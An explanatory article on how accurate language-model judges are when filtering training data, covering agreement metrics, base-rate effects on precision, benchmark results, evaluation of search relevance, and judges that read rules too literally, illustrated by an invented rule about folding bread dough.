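# Reliability of language models as judges for filtering training data

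## What a model judge does when it filters training data

Large language models learn from huge collections of text and, increasingly, from recorded attempts at tasks. Much of what developers collect is useless for training and some of it is harmful, so they sort it first. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, divides document selection methods into two families. Rule-based filtering applies hand-written heuristics, such as a minimum length or a limit on repeated lines. Model-based selection relies on a learned judgement. Developers often get that judgement by asking a general-purpose language model whether an item fits a description, yes or no. A language model used this way is a judge, and the step that keeps or drops items according to its verdicts is a filter.

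Developers turn to model judges because hand-written heuristics are crude and apply the same threshold to every page, whatever its subject. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judge 5,000 web pages, then compared its verdicts with those of standard heuristics. Depending on the heuristic, the model judged 31% to 65% of the discarded pages worth keeping. That finding depends on the accuracy of the model's verdicts, as does the quality of any dataset that a judge has filtered.

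### From candidate item to verdict

The developer starts with a pool of candidate items, such as web pages, tasks, or transcripts of an AI agent, and writes down a rule. From here on, "rule" means any statement that may or may not apply to an item, whether it is an instruction, a criterion, or a piece of knowledge that holds only under certain conditions. For each item, the judge receives a prompt containing the rule, the item, the question of whether the rule applies, and the required answer format. A short program then reads the judge's reply and keeps or discards the item. When the pool is large, nobody reads most of the items or most of the verdicts.

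The audit prompt that Yu and colleagues wrote, for example, tells the model to keep pages from which a reader can learn something, to remove spam, login pages, bare product listings and similar pages, and to ignore menus and footers. The model must return a structured record with a score for informative content, a verdict of "keep" or "remove", and a one-sentence reason. The audit used only the verdict. The researchers cut each page off at 24,000 characters and set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to zero. The judge marked 3,495 of the 5,000 pages "keep".

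In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on one criterion and one output at a time. They chose yes/no verdicts over graded scores because people can label yes/no criteria reproducibly, whereas graded scores require calibrating a scale, which is far more subjective. They also point out that a verdict may be used as a filtering decision, in which case its errors pass downstream.

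Pipelines often apply several filters in sequence. *GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for agents that operate Word, Excel and PowerPoint, used a language model to filter at three stages. First, the model received a user's request and a set of template documents, and chose the template in which an agent could carry out the request. Requests without a match were discarded. Next, a judge checked 79,075 tasks for defects, such as dependence on another application or on a table missing from the document, and kept 59,553. Finally, after an agent had attempted the tasks, a judge running on GPT-4.1 split each request into criteria and accepted the transcript only if it met all of them. This last judge agreed with human annotators on 86% of 100 randomly chosen transcripts. Wrongful rejections compound across stages. If each of three filters independently rejected 10% of the good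 items it received, about 27% of the original good items would be lost.

### What developers use it for, and what yes means

Model judges screen agent transcripts, as in *GUI-360°*. Their oldest use is selecting web text. In the pipeline that Yu and colleagues propose, a large model marks worthless pages for deletion and a much smaller model learns to imitate it. Developers also use judges to screen synthetic tasks, meaning tasks built by a model or program. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, a language model inspects each machine-learning task's description, files and processing script, judges the task on five dimensions such as validity and data quality, and passes only tasks that it marks as recommended.

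A model judge can also match rules or knowledge to tasks. A developer may have a collection of advice and a collection of tasks, and want training examples only where the advice fits the task. The template matching in *GUI-360°* is closely similar.

The remaining use is to find hazardous documents to remove, instead of documents to keep. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out knowledge relevant to biological threats by sending documents with two or more blocked keywords to a small trained classifier and removing those that scored above a threshold. The classifier was not a prompted language model, but its decision took the same form as a model judge's. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) warns that this kind of filter is hard to get right for dual-use information, which has both legitimate and dangerous applications.

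A yes from the judge means keep in some filters and remove in others, so the effect of an error depends on the filter. A false yes, where the judge answers yes but the rule does not apply, lets a bad item into the training set if yes means keep, and throws away a good item if yes means remove. A false no, where the judge answers no but the rule does apply, throws away a good item if yes means keep, and leaves a hazardous document in the corpus if yes means remove. To interpret a judge's accuracy figure, readers need to know which meaning the filter uses.

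### An example: when to fold bread dough

The example throughout is an invented rule: "Bread dough with 65 to 75% water by flour weight should be folded, not kneaded." Suppose a developer wants to pair this rule with baking tasks. For each task, the developer asks a model judge whether the rule applies, and keeps the pair if the answer is yes.

Bakers state water as a percentage of the flour alone, so flour counts as 100% and the ingredients together total more than that. The reason for the advice is that wet dough sticks to the hands and the work surface, which makes kneading awkward, and it can develop its gluten (the protein network that holds bread together) through rest and an occasional fold. The right answers below follow that evident purpose.

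| Item | Right answer | Reason | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 500 g flour and 350 g water | Yes | 350 / 500 = 70%, inside the range | Failing to calculate, because the item contains no percentage |
| (b) A 76% dough | Yes | It is slightly wetter than the range, so the reason for folding holds at least as strongly | Reading too literally: 76 is more than 75 |
| (c) A very sticky dough with no figures | Yes | Great stickiness is a sign of a wet dough | Demanding a stated number |
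| (d) A 55% dough | No | The dough is stiff and kneads well | Ignoring the range, because the topic fits |
| (e) A 55% dough made with 70% rye flour | No | The water is still 55% | Matching the wrong quantity: 70 lies between 65 and 75, but it is the share of rye |

A judge can also get the 500 g recipe wrong by dividing the water by the weight of the whole dough, 850 g. This gives 41%, so the judge answers no and appears to have done the arithmetic.

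The answer for the 76% dough is the most open to dispute. If 75% were a legal limit or a maximum dose, 76% would be outside it and "no" would be correct. Here 75% is roughly where a style of handling suits the dough, and nobody would go back to kneading because of one extra percentage point of water. The sticky dough also requires some inference, since dough can be sticky for other reasons, but a baker asked for advice on it would still suggest folding. A developer who disagrees can settle these cases differently, but needs to do so before measuring the judge, because every measure below presupposes a right answer.

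### Measuring the verdicts

Setting verdicts against right answers gives four outcomes.

| | True answer: yes | True answer: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge says yes** | correct yes (CY) | false yes (FY) |
| **Judge says no** | false no (FN) | correct no (CN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- precision = CY / (CY + FY), the share of the judge's yes verdicts that are correct;
- recall, or sensitivity = CY / (CY + FN), the share of true yes items to which the judge says yes;
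- specificity = CN / (CN + FY), the share of true no items to which the judge says no;
- balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2, where 50% is chance;
- base rate = (CY + FN) / all items, the share of candidates for which the true answer is yes.

When a filter is meant to remove bad data, its recall is the share of bad items it removes. In *DKL* (2026), a judge rated question-and-answer pairs for a test set from 1 to 10, and the filter dropped every pair rated below 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had found ill-formed, a recall of about 71%. That figure doesn't show how many sound pairs the filter also removed, which affects its precision.

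Cohen's kappa corrects plain agreement for luck:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the right answer, and p_e is the share expected to match by chance, given how often each is yes. For yes/no verdicts, p_e = (judge's yes share × true yes share) + (judge's no share × true no share). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

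The five doughs show why a single metric is not enough. A judge that calculates correctly but applies the rule literally would accept only the 500 g recipe and be right on three of the five items. A judge that looks only at the topic would accept all five, filtering out nothing, and also be right on three. Both have a plain accuracy of 60%, but their other scores differ. The literal judge has a precision of 100%, a recall of 33% and a specificity of 100%, with a balanced accuracy of 67% and a kappa of 0.29. The topic judge has a precision of 60%, a recall of 100% and a specificity of zero, with a balanced accuracy of 50% and a kappa of 0.

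Raw agreement can greatly overstate a judge's reliability. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. On one benchmark, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. Chance may not explain the whole gap, since the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people scored as ties. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78.

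### The base rate

Precision depends on the share of true matches in the candidate pool as well as on the judge. If 5% of 10,000 candidate items are true matches, a judge with 90% recall and 90% specificity correctly keeps 450 of the 500 matches and wrongly keeps 950 of the 9,500 non-matches. Precision is therefore 450 / 1,400, or about 32%.

In general, with base rate b:

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

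The same judge looks very different as b changes, though its balanced accuracy stays at 90% throughout.

| Base rate | True yes items in 10,000 | Correct yes | False yes | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% | 0.43 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 995 | 4% | 0.07 |

The low base rate in the bottom row is realistic. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) puts mathematics at less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most large text datasets come from. Matching rules to tasks tends to produce low base rates too, because most advice is irrelevant to most tasks. For example, 200 rules and 10,000 tasks make two million pairs, but the folding rule applies only to a small subset of baking tasks.

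To reach 90% precision at a 5% base rate with recall still at 90%, the judge could afford only 50 false yes verdicts among 9,500 true no items, a specificity of about 99.5%. At low base rates, then, a small gain in specificity is worth more to the kept set than a large gain in recall. (A developer can also raise the base rate first, with a cheap search that discards the obviously irrelevant pairs.)

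The same counts are less discouraging for a filter that removes documents. Suppose the 500 true yes items are hazardous documents. The filter removes 450 of them and leaves 50 among the 8,600 remaining documents, so the hazardous share falls from 5% to about 0.6%. It also removes 950 harmless documents, a tenth of the harmless material. Whether this tradeoff is acceptable depends on how useful those documents were and how much damage 50 hazardous ones can do.

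### Three things called reliability

People who call a judge reliable may mean that it gives the right answer, gives the same answer when asked again, or agrees with other judges. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff calls these properties accuracy, stability and replicability when discussing people who label texts for research. He ranks evidence of accuracy highest, followed by replicability and then stability.

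A filter needs a judge that agrees with the right answers, but those answers usually come from people, who don't always agree with each other. Peng and colleagues had two groups label their whole benchmark independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers then rechecked and settled the rest. If they had relied on one group alone, some of the judges' apparent errors would have been errors in the labels.

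A judge's agreement with itself across repeated runs is the easiest kind of reliability to measure and the easiest to read too much into. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small, older models score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the identical score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and were on average 23 points too high. The people in that study agreed with one another almost perfectly, so a vague standard is unlikely to explain the model's errors. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem when models chose between two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but strongly favoured answers in one position. Neither study used yes/no questions, but the same reasoning applies to them,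 because a judge can reject the 76% dough in all ten runs and be wrong each time.

Agreement with other judges is stronger evidence, though it has the same weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that high agreement among judges is not evidence of a valid evaluation. For example, if two judges make the same mistake of dividing the weight of the water by the weight of the whole dough, both will get 41% and answer no.

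Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum for their average error rate. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, compared two small OpenAI models on 29 pairs of closely matched answers and found that they reached the same verdict on 76% of them, with a kappa of 0.51. If two judges disagreed that often on yes/no questions, exactly one would be wrong on each of the disputed 24%, so their error rates would average at least 12%. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, because both judges can be wrong about the same item. Finding the maximum requires items whose right answers someone has worked out independently.

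## How often current judges get yes/no questions right

In June 2026, Peng and colleagues released RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items for which they had worked out yes/no answers. The best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on transcripts of coding agents. In other yes/no tests from the second half of 2026, with different judges and questions, models matched the human answer on roughly 70% to 85% of items.

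### The RuVerBench results

Each RuVerBench item pairs one model output with one criterion, which the researchers call a rubric, and the judge decides whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items, the output is a long research report, and the criterion might require certain facts in a row of a table. In the other 843, the output is a coding agent's transcript, and the criterion might require the agent to read a file before editing it. The criteria come from four earlier benchmarks. Two groups labeled every item. Labeling the items and settling the disagreements took about 500 hours of skilled work.

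Eighteen models then judged the items one criterion at a time, nearly all with reasoning modes on. Peng and colleagues accessed the closed models between 17 April and 18 May 2026. In each domain, they computed balanced accuracy for each of four kinds of criteria and averaged the four. The tables give the results for eight of the judges, in percent.

| Research reports | Facts | Logic | Numbers | Format | Overall |
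|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 93.8 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 94.6 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.3 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0 | 86.4 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 91.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.3 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 88.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 82.1 | 85.9 | 91.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.2 | 53.4 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 51.6 |

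| Coding transcripts | Rules | Tools | Planning | Task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 87.3 | 90.3 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.0 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.8 | 59.2 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
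| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.2 | 72.0 | 62.8 | 56.8 | 61.7 |

Nine models scored above 90% on research reports, so the choice among the top judges made little difference there. The choice of judge mattered much more on coding transcripts, where ten of the eighteen models scored below 80%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, came within seven points of the best judge on reports but trailed by almost eighteen on transcripts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, scored barely better than chance on reports.

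People scored about the same as the best judges. Against the final labels, the two groups of human labellers averaged 94.49% on reports and 90.50% on transcripts. This comparison somewhat favours people, because both groups count as right wherever they agreed. On transcripts, GPT-5.4 scored higher than the researchers' internal group (86.24%) but lower than the hired annotators (94.76%).

All the judges except Llama scored between 85.0% and 93.8% on criteria about counts, dates, time windows and numeric limits. Most did worse on Logic, which covers chains of reasoning, causes and implicit conditions. Applying the folding rule takes both skills, since the judge has to work out the water percentage and see why the range is there.

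However, a judge can get a high Numbers score on RuVerBench by reading numbers more literally than the developer of a baking dataset would want. The benchmark's annotators were instructed to answer yes only on positive evidence and to fail approximate values unless the criterion allows approximation. They would therefore answer no for both the 76% dough and the very sticky dough with no figures.

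Small score gaps between judges on coding transcripts are weak evidence that one judge is better. Only 145 of the 843 items have a true answer of "no", and the Planning and Tools categories contain about 90 items each. If items whose true answer is "no" are equally common in every category, those two have about 15 each, and one extra false "yes" lowers the category score by about three points. Scores also vary between identical runs. Among the six models that Peng and colleagues ran repeatedly, the standard deviation of the overall coding score ranged from 0.25 to 1.08 points.

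### Long transcripts and missing ambiguity

The transcripts average 49,400 tokens (word fragments), against 7,100 for the reports, and some run to 180 turns. The evidence for one criterion may be spread across several places, such as an early tool call, a failed attempt and a later repair. A criterion about tool use can require the judge to check every call, because one violation anywhere makes the answer no. A judge that reads only the passage that looks most relevant will miss a violation elsewhere. The labelling groups also did worse on transcripts, on average. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the criteria and the share of items whose correct answer is yes also differ between the domains. A filter that matches rules to short tasks avoids the problem of scattered evidence, but a filter over agent transcripts, such as the last stage of *GUI-360°*, has to deal with it.

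RuVerBench is also cleaner than most collections of rules are likely to be. Before labelling began, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that required a subjective preference, depended on missing information, or combined several independent conditions. One of the removed criteria asked for the "most up-to-date" information without fixing a date. They dropped about 6% of the source criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. If the best research judge had guessed on an extra 6% of items, its score would have fallen from 94.7% to about 92%.

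The loss could be larger on an uncleaned collection of rules. Advice written for people often packs several conditions into one sentence or uses vague terms, such as "wet dough" with no indication of how wet. A developer can split or discard such rules before filtering, which makes RuVerBench a better guide to how the judges will perform. RuVerBench provides no estimate of how well judges would apply these rules if they had to be kept as written.

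### Other tests from the second half of 2026

Newer models do not necessarily score higher on other questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three fast, lower-priced models on 19 September 2026. On RiceChem, where the judge decides whether a student's chemistry answer contains a given point, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the teaching assistant's mark on 79.2% of items, GPT-5.6 Luna on 77.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 76.1%. On HealthBench, where the judge decides whether a chatbot's reply shows a given behaviour, Gemini matched the majority of human raters on 79.6% of items, DeepSeek on 76.4% and Luna on 70.4%.

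These are plain accuracies, so they aren't directly comparable with RuVerBench's balanced accuracies. The models are also from a cheaper tier, and the labels are weaker evidence of the right answer because a single teaching assistant's mark can be wrong and a majority vote can be close. Still, the researchers gave every judge the criteria as written, without examples or tuning, which is how a developer is likely to start. It is reasonable to worry that a cheap judge with an untested prompt will be wrong 20% to 30% of the time.

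A respectable score can even belong to a judge that adds nothing. In July 2026, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had eight judges assess 624 citations. For each citation, one question was whether the source was relevant to the claim, and another was whether the source supported it. They reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

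F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On relevance, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 (0.908) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest (0.700). But 79.3% of the sources were relevant, so a judge that always answered yes would have a precision of 0.793, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.885, higher than six of the eight models. That judge's kappa would be zero, compared with 0.636 for GPT-5-mini and 0.322 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On factual support, where only 18.4% of the true answers were yes, F1 ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the ranking is uninformative.

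The wording of the relevance question caused some of the trouble. Leung and colleagues got their labels from a council of six models, and a person then reviewed the verdicts. The council split on 263 relevance decisions, most often because a source covered the right topic but contradicted the claim, and the question didn't make clear whether such a source counted as relevant. On these disputed cases, GPT-5-mini's F1 fell to 0.832 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 0.420.

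Human annotators disagree with one another, which limits how closely a model can be expected to agree with them. In *FinResearchBench II* (July 2026), three experts and three models judged 4,052 pairs of a financial report and a criterion. Models and experts agreed on 84.8% of the pairs on average, and the experts agreed with one another on 81.1%. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (October 2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 could judge if a caption matches an image. o3 agreed with the majority of three annotators on 82.6% of the image-caption pairs (kappa 0.65). The researchers concluded that o3 was close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one, and they kept the human labels as their standard.

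### Search relevance and the dispute over UMBRELA

Search is the oldest setting for this kind of judgement. To compare search engines, researchers collect queries and decide whether each passage an engine returns answers the query. This question has the same form as asking whether a rule applies to a task. At TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, trained assessors make these decisions, and the organisers use them to score and rank the competing systems.

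In 2024 the organisers of one TREC track tried replacing the assessors with UMBRELA, an open-source tool that prompts a language model to grade a passage's relevance. Each competing system answered 301 queries with 100 ranked passages per query. The organisers ranked the systems once by UMBRELA's grades and once by human grades, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = 1 − 2 × (share of system pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order)

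A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Tau was 0.89 here, so the rankings differed on only one pair in eighteen. The organisers concluded that automatic judgements could replace manual ones for measuring how well whole systems perform.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, rejected that conclusion, and their January 2026 revision adds to their argument. Tau can be high partly because any method would rank the weak systems at the bottom. Researchers claiming an advance care about comparisons among the best systems, and among the top 20, tau fell to 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about 24% of pairs.

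Clarke and Dietz had also entered a system designed to exploit a model judge. It pooled passages from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o judge them, and ordered the results largely by those judgments. The system ranked 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades. In a simulation, Clarke and Dietz then re-ranked every system's results by UMBRELA's grades before scoring them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades. Among the top five systems, the rank correlation (tau) between UMBRELA's and human grades fell to −0.40.

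Their evidence has limits, which they partly acknowledge. People judged only 27 of the queries, so chance may explain some of the reshuffling at the top. Re-ranking by UMBRELA's grades also improved the systems' results, as judged by the human assessors, so the grades do carry information about relevance. The objection is to using them as the final measure. Significance tests run on model judgements also produced a very high rate of false positives in Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024).

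### Right on average and wrong on single items

Both sides of that dispute are about rankings of systems, and a judge can rank systems well while getting many passages wrong. Suppose a share b of a system's results is truly relevant. The share that the judge calls relevant will be:

judged share = (1 − specificity) + (recall + specificity − 1) × b

The judged share rises with b whenever recall and specificity add up to more than 1, which is the same as the judge's balanced accuracy being above 50%. Any judge better than chance will therefore rank the systems correctly, given enough passages, if its error rates are the same on all of them.

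Suppose a judge has 90% recall and 70% specificity, and it evaluates two systems whose results are 60% and 50% relevant. It will call 66% and 60% of the results relevant. Both figures are too high, but the better system still ranks first. Errors matter more in filtering, which acts on each verdict separately, than in ranking, which averages over many. If a developer kept every passage the judge approved from the weaker system, a quarter of the resulting dataset would be irrelevant.

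The formula also explains what Clarke and Dietz found. Their own entry selected passages that a model rated highly, so it received far more than its share of false yes verdicts, which broke the assumption of equal error rates. The top systems had similar values of b, so small differences in error rates, or chance, could swap their rankings. A data filter has the same problem if the developer has already used the judge to generate or select the candidate items.

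*NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, August 2026) compared three language models with four domain experts on 812 query-document pairs from a Brazilian collection of legal documents. The models agreed only modestly with the experts on single pairs, with a kappa between 0.32 and 0.53, and tended to grade too generously. But when the researchers ranked 15 search systems by the models' grades, tau against the human ranking often exceeded 0.90 for two measures that reward placing relevant documents near the top. The rankings were less reliable for precision and recall among the first ten results, and Fernandes and colleagues advise against using model grades for those measures.

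Small models can do worse on single passages. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on yes/no relevance judgments from two TREC collections. Kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, and false yes verdicts outnumbered false no verdicts in every test.

High overall agreement is a particularly poor guide when a filter must find a few bad items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined model judges that check the labels in a test of grammar. About 5.5% of the items in one collection were faulty, but a panel of models flagged only 1.7%. Even if every flag had been correct, the panel would have found less than a third of the faults. It looked accurate because it accepted nearly every label and most labels were correct.

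### Where the disagreements fall

Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, found that judges' errors are unevenly distributed. They took verdicts from four older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Llama 3.1) on two TREC collections, grouped the query-passage pairs by similarity of meaning, and measured agreement with human assessors within each group. For some queries, agreement was high in one group and close to zero in another. A developer therefore can't treat an average error rate as the rate for each rule.

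Models did worst on queries that asked for definitions, involved policy, or were ambiguous. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, human assessors accepted passages about coverage of breathing-support machines, while the models rejected them because they used a narrower technical meaning. On queries about costs, such as the cost of installing a wind turbine, models sometimes accepted only passages with explicit figures and sometimes accepted unrelated financial text. Mohtadi and Demartini attribute the errors to filtering too strictly and matching words too loosely, both of which occur in the same models.

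When a filter has many rules, a good average can hide rules on which the judge is nearly useless. If a judge gets 95% of verdicts right on 190 rules and 50% right on the other 10, its average is still about 93%, assuming all the rules come up equally often. A hand check of only a few verdicts per rule might not reveal the problem with those 10.

Some apparent model errors are errors by the human judges. Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, had GPT-4o and four smaller open-weight models re-judge 18,284 pairs of a query and a two-minute podcast segment from 2020 and 2021. The system rankings based on the models' grades had a tau of 0.79 to 0.85 against the human ranking for the 2020 collection, but only 0.41 to 0.62 for 2021, even though the models and the kind of material were the same.

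The human labels are probably part of the explanation. For 11.4% of the pairs in 2021, all five models judged the pair clearly relevant but the original assessor had judged it irrelevant, compared with 2.5% in 2020. Mansour and colleagues picked 22 of the pairs with the sharpest disagreement across both years and asked three search researchers to judge them afresh. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the researchers' agreement was between 0.71 and 0.86 with the models' majority verdict, and between −0.55 and −0.77 with the original assessors. These 22 extreme cases can't establish how often the models were right overall, but they show the risk of relying on one person's labels, as TREC did by using a single assessor for each podcast topic.

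### Applying a published score to another filter

Published scores are most useful for ruling out weak judges. A model that performs near chance on clear criteria, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did on research reports, is unlikely to apply a developer's vaguer criteria reliably. A passing score is much weaker evidence of the quality of the data that the filter will keep.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show how errors divide between missed positives and false positives. GPT-5.4's 89.4% on coding transcripts could mean 99% recall and 79.8% specificity, or the reverse. At a base rate of 5%, precision would be about 21% in the first case and about 81% in the second. Even at Gemini's 94.7%, precision would be only about 48% if recall and specificity were equal. A developer therefore needs the recall and specificity behind a score, and an estimate of the base rate in the candidate pool.

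Most of RuVerBench's judges ran with extended reasoning and judged one criterion per call, so its results may not apply when a developer turns reasoning off or bundles criteria to save money. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (November 2026) found that prompt examples skewed towards yes pushed a judge's acceptance rate far above the human rate, and it recommends checking the judge against human judgments on each new kind of data.

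No published benchmark score shows whether a judge applying the folding rule accepts a dough with 76% water, calculates the percentage from grams, or mistakes 70% rye for 70% water. The developer can find out by labelling baking tasks from the candidate pool, including enough of these near misses to expose each error, and running the judge on them with the prompt and settings that the filter will use.

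## Reading a rule too literally or adding to it

A judge that rejects the 76% dough because 76 is more than 75 is reading the rule too literally, since it follows the wording even though the rule's evident purpose supports accepting the dough. If a judge rejects the very sticky dough because the task gives no percentage, it has added a requirement that is not in the rule, an error called requirement expansion.

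Adding conditions to a rule can cause a false no but not a false yes, because each added condition makes a yes harder to reach. Reading a rule too literally usually causes a false no as well, since rules tend to describe the typical case and omit similar ones. But it can also cause a false yes. A gluten-free dough with 70% water fits the wording of the folding rule, but folding is meant to develop gluten, and this dough has none.

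### Recognising the errors in a judge's reason

Many filters ask the judge for a short reason along with its verdict. These made-up examples of reasons for a wrong "no" show how reading a rule too literally differs from adding to it.

| Item | Over-literal application | Requirement expansion |
|---|---|---|
| (b) A 76% dough | The dough has 76% water, and the rule covers 65 to 75%. | The task does not mention that the dough is hard to knead. |
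| (c) A very sticky dough with no figures | The rule depends on water content, and stickiness is a different property. | The task does not state a water percentage. |

An over-literal reason may contain only true statements and conditions taken from the rule, yet miss the rule's point. Requirement expansion adds a condition that isn't in the rule, often with a word like "explicitly". The two errors are similar in the sticky dough example because the rule mentions a percentage. However, the rule concerns how much water the dough contains and doesn't require the task to state the figure.

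Peng and colleagues give a real example of requirement expansion from RuVerBench. A research report described GitHub's filters for matches with public code, which was enough to meet the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the criterion unmet because the report did not explicitly call the filters a necessary mitigation measure.

### Experiments on wording and purpose

The most direct experiments suggest that models are not simply literal-minded, though cases like these could give that impression. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested whether models take account of a rule's purpose as people do, using short stories about four everyday rules, with four cases for each rule. In one story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop pets from disturbing its customers.

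| | Purpose broken | Purpose respected |
|---|---|---|
| **Wording broken** | A customer brings an unruly dog | A blind customer brings a well-trained guide dog |
| **Wording respected** | A customer brings a naughty monkey | Some colleagues have dinner |

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the character had broken the rule. The first experiment compared 115 people with four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B), each run 240 times. The stories came from earlier published research, so the models might have memorised them. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a matching set after the models' training cutoffs and gave each person or model run one of the two sets.

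Wording and purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model. On the published stories, breaking a rule's wording raised the rating by 3.08 points for people and by 3.08 to 4.2 points for the models, so wording affected the models' ratings at least as much as people's. Breaking the rule's purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.56 points.

The researchers had matched the two sets of stories carefully and predicted that wording and purpose would each count as much in the new stories as in the published ones. But people relied less on wording in the new stories, where its effect fell to 2.78 points. The models shifted in the same direction, to between 2.62 and 3.54 points for wording and 2.43 to 3.19 for purpose. The human shift was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, while the models' shifts were larger. Nunes and colleagues take the shared direction as evidence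 that the models understand rules, since they responded to a difference that the experimenters had not noticed. Familiarity with the published stories may still explain why the models shifted further.

In a second experiment, four newer, cheaper models (Qwen 3 235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash) rated the stories under four system prompts, with the rating scale running in either direction. The models' average ratings for each case still correlated with the human averages (median 0.91, minimum 0.775). The prompts and scales changed the size of the effects but did not remove them. At every setting, wording had a larger effect (1.75 to 2.72) than purpose (0.8 to 1.19).

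### Yes/no answers to the same stories

Other experiments in the series are closer to a data filter because they required a yes or a no. The researchers also added an irrelevant remark to the prompt, either that the model had only four seconds to answer or that it had to reflect for fifteen seconds first. The remark could not change how long a model worked, since the models replied with a single token.

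GPT-4o and Llama were unaffected. But in 54% of the "four seconds" runs and 70% of the "fifteen seconds" runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro said that a character who had broken only the wording, such as the guide dog's owner, had broken the rule. For Claude 3 Opus the figures were 89% and 98%. When a character had broken only the purpose, Claude found a violation in 18% and 24% of runs. When asked for a yes/no answer, Claude therefore mostly followed the wording. All four of the newer models also changed their answers with the remark, though in different ways. An irrelevant sentence can therefore change a judge's verdicts when a rule's wording and purpose conflict.

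People also give more weight to a rule's wording than to its purpose, especially when they have time to think. In the earlier human data, among people who had to wait before answering, breaking the wording raised the share who said the rule was broken by 66 percentage points, and breaking the purpose raised it by 24. Among people under time pressure, the effects were 48 and 39 points. A careful person would often follow the wording, and doing so is an error only where the developer has good reason to want the other answer.

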